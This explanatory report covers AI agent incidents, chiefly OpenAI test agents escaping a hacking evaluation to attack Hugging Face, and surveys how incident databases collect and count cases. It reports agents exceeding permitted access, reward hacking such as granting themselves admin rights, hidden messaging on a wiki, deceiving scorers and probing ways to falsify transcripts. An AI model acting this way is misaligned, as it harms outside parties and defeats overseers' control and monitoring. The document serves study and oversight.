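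The delays start from different events, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that organisations which monitored their tests closely found problems much sooner. The UK institute's test began on 25 July, its monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack and which systems to leave alone, but not what they could do on the open internet. It identified 19 events in which agents went too far. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another company's models for the rest. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that the other company's agent had left in public. In the other, it put attack code on a server that the public could reach. The plan failed, and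 there is no evidence that anyone outside connected to the server.

At Irregular, the agents were told that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. This failure differed from the attack on Hugging Face because the model did not cheat. It had no reason to doubt that the site was part of the exercise, and it followed the instructions it had been given for the fictional target. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same testing environment.

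The agents on the German wiki were not taking a security test. They were allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that in May the agents discovered they could post on the wiki, used it as a message board, and kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages. The incident is weaker evidence of dangerous ability than the Hugging Face attack, but stronger evidence that such behaviour didn't depend on a test that invited hacking.

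More cases emerged in the autumn. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the July attack.

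By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents had also sent training and test data to outside services, and that OpenAI had removed users' images from hosting sites. OpenAI still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most serious case, and said so again to ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

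### A failure of security

At first OpenAI treated the attack mainly as a security problem, as the title of its 21 July statement suggests (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). It had good reason to, since the agents got out through weaknesses in software that OpenAI ran, and the company had not applied its usual monitoring to the test.

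In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi argues that the attack was also "a failure of oversight" because OpenAI knew that its models often tried to get out of sandboxes. OpenAI's later technical report strengthened this argument by revealing the earlier warnings.

OpenAI later tested safeguards by running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products. In some tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. If each agent decided independently, a hundredfold drop would turn 700 attackers into about seven. But most joined after reading the board, so the effect could be larger or smaller. With fewer agents misbehaving, the board might never have formed, but a single note could still have drawn in others.

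The agents were told to hack, but their instructions limited them to a particular flaw in a particular program. Some critics object to the idea that an AI broke into Hugging Face by itself. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that the AI had followed its instructions. He is right about the safeguards, and that decision is important, but the agents went beyond their instructions when they hacked Hugging Face.

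### A failure of training

OpenAI has since changed its assessment. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It also reviewed earlier training and found several examples of how the models could have learned to use such strategies.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site did not allow. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Both episodes are reward hacking of the kind that coding models had shown for years. Training then made similar behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased over one of the runs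 that led to the research model.

Agents had also learned to communicate without permission. OpenAI trains models to cooperate through an approved tool, and thinks some of them generalised from this to improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. Because these patterns were found after the event in one run, they don't prove that training caused the attack, but they preceded it and match what the agents did.

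thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argues that better safeguards will not be enough, and that companies have to fix the training but do not know how. The post cites tests by the UK institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8 per cent, so the tendency was not limited to one unreleased model or one company.

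This attack required failures in both security and training. The research model could not have reached Hugging Face from a secure sandbox, and an agent that stopped when its task was impossible would have had no reason to leave even a weak one. But the other cases suggest that training deserves more weight. At the UK institute and on the German wiki, agents went beyond their task without needing to break out of anything. Many useful agents need internet access, and a sandbox cannot protect the outside world from an agent that is allowed to access it.

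OpenAI called the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Although the attack was unusually severe, these conditions were not unusual. OpenAI's own report says it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training, and the company trains models to persist and cooperate because customers want both.

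Giving models an approved way to stop can reduce cheating, as it did on Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from other agents. But rewarding models for stopping works only if the reward is higher than for cheating successfully, which requires a scoring method that distinguishes the two.

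### How alarming the attack was

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that similar models could lead to a loss of control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also argues for alarm, while acknowledging as mitigating facts that the agents were taking a hacking test, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, and that the testing environment may have been badly set up. It responds that researchers had been worried about exactly this kind of behavior, in which an AI does what it was told in a way nobody wanted. It compares the attack to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them.

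Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, was more suspicious. He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts blame away from the company and makes its product seem almost alive. AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful technology, but the later evidence doesn't fit the publicity explanation well. The technical report documents warnings that OpenAI missed, and Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI said anything.

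The attack is good evidence that agents can find new security flaws, share them and carry out a large intrusion without anyone directing them. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if a more harmful goal were within reach. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, and the comparison with paperclips depends on this.

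Sceptics tend to overlook that safety filters hindered the defence. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the filters on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic got in the way. OpenAI had switched such filters off for the attacking agents, which it was testing. As thezvi points out, Hugging Face had not joined the programmes that give trusted defenders wider access, so part of the problem was avoidable.

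### New controls and a lawsuit

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule been in place, it would have applied to a severe alert like the one of 27 June.

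Fifteen states still demanded more information after these steps, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. That word is misleading, because the model was only for internal research and escaped its test.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and obstructing its inquiries. The attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and that some others involved government databases with sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the lawsuit singled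 it out for something every major AI company had experienced.

The same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, they will have access to some of the company's unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it can examine training, which the August investigation had to leave out.

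## How incidents are collected, checked and counted

Few AI failures get the scrutiny that outside researchers gave the attack on Hugging Face. For most, the only lasting record is an entry in a public database, which an editor wrote from news reports. Journalists and politicians quote yearly totals counted from these entries.

### How a deleted inbox became number 1542

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, began deleting Summer Yue's emails and continued despite her commands to stop. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Incident Database lists the case as number 1542.

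Anyone can submit a link to a published report through a form on the AI Incident Database's site, which compares it with existing reports. The project asks people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, because it uses borderline cases to work out its criteria. An editor then decides whether the event caused or nearly caused real harm, and whether to give it a new incident number or add the report to an existing incident. The site names only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor.

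Number 1526 concerns scam advertisements from 4 June, so if the editors issue numbers in order, they numbered Yue's case more than three months after it happened.

According to the entry's title, the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails. Most titles in the database contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", because the editors summarise published reports and don't investigate the incidents themselves. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), a separate set of case files, instead reports that the agent deleted emails in bulk, and dates the event a day earlier. Readers would have to go back to the original reports to find out whether Yue lost her emails.

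Later reports on an incident go under the same number and don't replace the earlier ones. McGregor (2021) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the database keeps several accounts because people often disagree about what happened. Incident 3, for example, had 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they differed on how far the technology was to blame. McGregor modelled the numbers partly on CVE, a public list that gives each software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

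Incident numbers are convenient labels but a poor unit of measurement, because some cover much more than others. Number 3 covers two crashes that killed 346 people. Number 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord, a chat service, reportedly banned by mistake, and number 1547 covers Waymo cars that entered closed construction zones in two states. But two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart have separate numbers, as do two sets of AI-made videos of voters arriving at an airport in Kosovo, one supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other opposing him. Each decision to group or separate events is reasonable by itself, but the total depends on many such decisions.

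### Catalogues with other rules

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of human editors to compile its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and publishes AI-generated summaries, labels and reasons for the labels. In mid-September 2026 it had about 17,629 entries, almost eleven times the number of incident IDs that the AI Incident Database had issued by the end of July.

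Much of the difference comes from *hazards*, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so yet. Of 17 entries from 12 to 14 September, eight were hazards. They included warnings by China's minister of state security and the UN's human rights commissioner, and a theoretical study of people's dependence on chatbots. Two of the eight covered the same call by AI executives to slow development. Another entry, labelled an incident, was about a Ukrainian naval drone that destroyed a Russian one, as its operators intended.

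Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, compares the two approaches. Human editors produce better records, but they work slowly, and their coverage leans towards English-language media and well-known cases. The OECD's software covers many languages and finds far more incidents.

The reputation consultant Charlie Pownall started the AIAAIC Repository in 2019. It collects "controversies" as well as incidents, so it can list a dispute over a system before the system has harmed anyone.

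Security catalogues record methods of attack. MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs CVE, also publishes ATLAS, which describes the steps an attacker can take against an AI system and illustrates them with case studies, including Tay as an example of poisoning. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has a CVE number although Microsoft knew of no affected customers. A security team needs to know about such a flaw before anyone exploits it, whereas a list of harms has less reason to include it.

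### What 148 new entries contain

The editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton, the lead editor, grouped them by theme, here in shortened wording:

| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and other influence campaigns | 25 |
| Errors in legal documents, journalism and other records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
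| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other deceptive media | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Most of these entries are about misuse. The groups on scams, influence campaigns, sexual images and deceptive media make up 76 of the 148, and in nearly all of them somebody used AI to deceive or abuse other people. When a cloned voice convinces a mother that kidnappers have her daughter, the software has done what its user wanted. At least three of the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity also concern suspected criminals, including a ransomware operator, who used AI.

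Specification gaming and brittleness account for a much smaller part. In a clear case of brittleness, one of the Chicago delivery robots crashed because it failed to detect the bus shelter's glass. The 19 entries on faulty records include many invented citations, which come largely from training that rewards plausible answers. Nobody can calculate an exact share from the table because its themes mostly describe the harm and the setting, not the cause.

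The table also reflects what the editor decided to look for. Fourteen of the 25 entries on influence campaigns concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports about an election there led him to look closely at local news and then work backwards in time. His search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, but Kosovo's share of the entries doesn't show that it had more AI-made political deception than the rest of the world combined.

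Atherton's interests can shape the database this much because he does so much of the work. The site's leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents, more than half of all the incident numbers issued by July 2026. Anonymous contributors come next with 156.

### Agreeing on the cause

A list of incidents is more useful if it also classifies why things went wrong. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), Peter Scott and Roman Yampolskiy proposed sorting failures by their consequences, the kind of agency behind them (from accident and negligence to malice), how preventable they were, and the stage of a product's life at which the fault entered.

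The Uber crash in Tempe shows how hard it can be to classify a failure by the stage at which the fault entered. The consequence, a pedestrian's death, is clear, and negligence seems a fair description of the agency. But the fault could have entered during design, when nobody allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or during operation, when the safety driver watched a television show. Both answers fit the NTSB's findings. Knowing the stage also does little to identify the kind of fault, since engineers can choose a wrong objective and overlook unfamiliar conditions at the same stage.

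The database uses a scheme by Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor that starts from what outsiders can find out. It covers a system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. The press nearly always reports what a system was for and often how it worked, but experts usually have to infer the technical cause, so the scheme lets them mark a cause as known or only possible.

To find out whether such inferences are reliable, two people can classify the same entries separately. The plain percentage on which they agree can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of them labels 80 out of 100 entries "misuse" and the other 20 "malfunction". If they handed out these labels at random, they would still agree on about 68 entries, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76, they have gained only 8 of the 32 points available above chance. The usual measure,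 *Cohen's kappa*, is then

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A table of causes without a score like this can look more solid than it is.

McGregor hoped that documentation and software would help people classify incidents consistently. But he also let organisations add their own schemes without agreeing on a common one, because the database's sponsors had very different views. Members of the project later reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, that some uncertainty about causes and harm is unavoidable.

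### From 233 incidents to 362

Stanford HAI, using the AI Incident Database, counts 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. These counts do not measure the rate at which AI systems fail, although the increase looks like the growth that Yampolskiy predicted in 2016.

Let U be the amount of AI use, r the number of harmful events per use, and p the chance that a harmful event gets into the database. The recorded number is then

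N = U × r × p.

The database gives only N, which grew by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled over that period and p stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22 per cent, since 1.55/2 is about 0.78. With p unchanged, harm per use rose only if use grew by less than 55 per cent.

Nobody has a good figure for U. The AI Index has two candidates, which HaystackID summarises. Global corporate investment in AI roughly doubled in 2025, and 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI, compared with 78 per cent in the previous year's edition. They point in opposite directions:

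| Measure of use | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +55% |
| Share of organisations using AI | 13% | +38% |
| Corporate investment in AI | About 100% | −22% |

Both measures are poor. The survey counts an organisation once whether it has a single chatbot or ten thousand agents, so it misses most of the growth in use. Investment includes money for products that customers may not use for years. Use probably grew by well over 13 per cent, but harm per use could still have gone up or down.

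The chance that a harmful event is recorded also changes. If use doubled and editors became 50 per cent more likely to catch a harmful event, harm per use fell by almost half. If use doubled but newspapers lost interest and the chance of recording halved, harm per use rose by 55 per cent. There is some evidence of such changes. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites an analysis that attributed a dip in recorded incidents in 2022 to limits on collection rather than a real decline.

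Editors also keep adding cases from past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the figures, warns that totals for past years change and that incidents are probably undercounted, especially where there is less media coverage. The 2024 edition of the AI Index gave 123 incidents for 2023, while the growth rate in the next edition implies about 149, a fifth more after another year of collecting.

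The OECD has tried to correct for the growth of AI by comparing incident coverage with AI news coverage overall. According to the introduction to its incident monitor, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly compares 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, by their share of coverage. These shares track what the press finds important better than raw counts do, but they are weak evidence about safety, because the share of incidents would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

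Aviation has a much better denominator, the passenger mile. McGregor cites an estimate that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Robotaxis come close, since researchers can divide crashes by miles driven. AI as a whole has no equivalent, because a taxi ride, a sepsis score and a cloned voice have no common unit.

### The tanks and the clouds

Some stories appear in lists of AI failures although nobody can show that they happened. In the best known, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on the test photographs but failed in the field. Someone had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker used a version of the story as an example of a learning mistake.

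Gwern Branwen, whose list of examples went into Krakovna's, looked for the source of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they disagreed on details such as whether the network had detected the weather or the time of day. He traced none of them to a report by the people who had supposedly trained the network. Branwen thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard about research on spotting tanks in photographs and asked whether the network might only be detecting a difference in lighting. People who retold the story later seem to have presented this possibility as a finding.

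This doesn't prove that no such network existed, since military research can stay secret. But an author who wants to make the point about shortcuts can instead cite the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals, a documented case with data that other researchers can examine.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

The drone story was no more reliable, although it had a named source. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission to fire. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give orders.

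Newspapers around the world repeated the story in early June. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

Every article about the case depended on one talk, but the named officer, respected host and large number of articles would have made it look well supported to anyone compiling a list. Software that groups news by event can't easily distinguish a hundred independent reports from a hundred copies. A human editor who asked for the simulation's name or the date it was run would have found neither.

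Both stories also spread because they fit a theory neatly. The tank story illustrates brittleness and the drone story illustrates specification gaming, and people tend to check a good illustration less carefully than a surprising claim. Articles and talks that retell such stories usually leave out the denial. A database that keeps later reports under the same incident number makes the stories easier to deal with, because the denial appears beside the original claim.

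### Reports that companies have to file

News-based databases can include only what somebody decided to publish. Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to officials:

| Law | Who has to report | From | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Usually 15 days, sooner for deaths |
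| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2027 | 72 hours |

The rules for high-risk systems would have started in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July.

These laws should produce more complete records of the worst cases, because a company that fails to report one risks a fine. They will not replace the news-based databases, since their reporting thresholds are high. California's law covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single event. The deletion at PocketOS and the invented court decisions fall far below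 these thresholds.

Even the attack on Hugging Face might not count as an incident under the California law. No injuries have been reported. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises a catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scorer, and ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not honesty. OpenAI could still argue that deceiving a scorer is different from getting around the company's controls.

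California also keeps the reports confidential. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names, which will help show how many serious incidents occur, but engineers will learn little from it about any one of them. For details, outsiders will still depend on the press and on what companies choose to disclose.

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee honest reports, as Cruise's false report to federal investigators showed. The duty works best when officials can check reports against other evidence, and when it covers ordinary events as well as disasters. American rules for automated cars require companies to report crashes regardless of fault, which is one reason researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rates.

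### Forty-four incidents with agents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more specialised collection of 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

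The cases came from three places. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. An AI agent found the other 24 in public documents, including 21 in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic's large share is better evidence of how much it publishes than of how badly its models behave, because a company that published nothing would not appear among the public cases.

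METR had Claude Opus 4.7 score the severity of each case within its tier, even though seven of the cases were about Claude Opus 4.7 itself. METR publishes its instructions and scores, so other people can repeat the grading with another model.

No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. METR reached that conclusion before the investigation of the July attack, which found agents testing ways to falsify their own transcripts, the kind of record that incident lists depend on. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

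### Asking why an agent did it

After a serious crash, the NTSB can obtain a car's records, interview the people involved and publish its findings even if the company objects. AI incidents rarely get a similar investigation. AI Investigations found no published formal investigation of any of its cases so far, including those of Yue's inbox and the database that Replit's agent deleted during a code freeze.

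In late July 2026 METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). An investigation should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause, such as training runs that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fixes address it.

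A full investigation would require far more access than outsiders normally get. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests *ablation* tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. All this could take months, so METR accepts that a narrower investigation may have to come first. The August report on Hugging Face came from a narrower investigation, under terms that Redwood Research and METR had agreed with OpenAI.

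Such work is needed even if we don't assume the worst about AI. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model can do something bad for a harmless reason, and that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons. For example, the model at Irregular attacked a real website because it mistook the site for the test's fictional target.

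However, companies have an interest in the harmless explanation and may settle on it too soon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter blamed misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals, for break-ins by Anthropic's models at outside organisations, and the company later retreated from that position. A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why the model then broke into other organisations.

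By October METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These arrangements remain voluntary, so the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a company should be its embedded evaluator.
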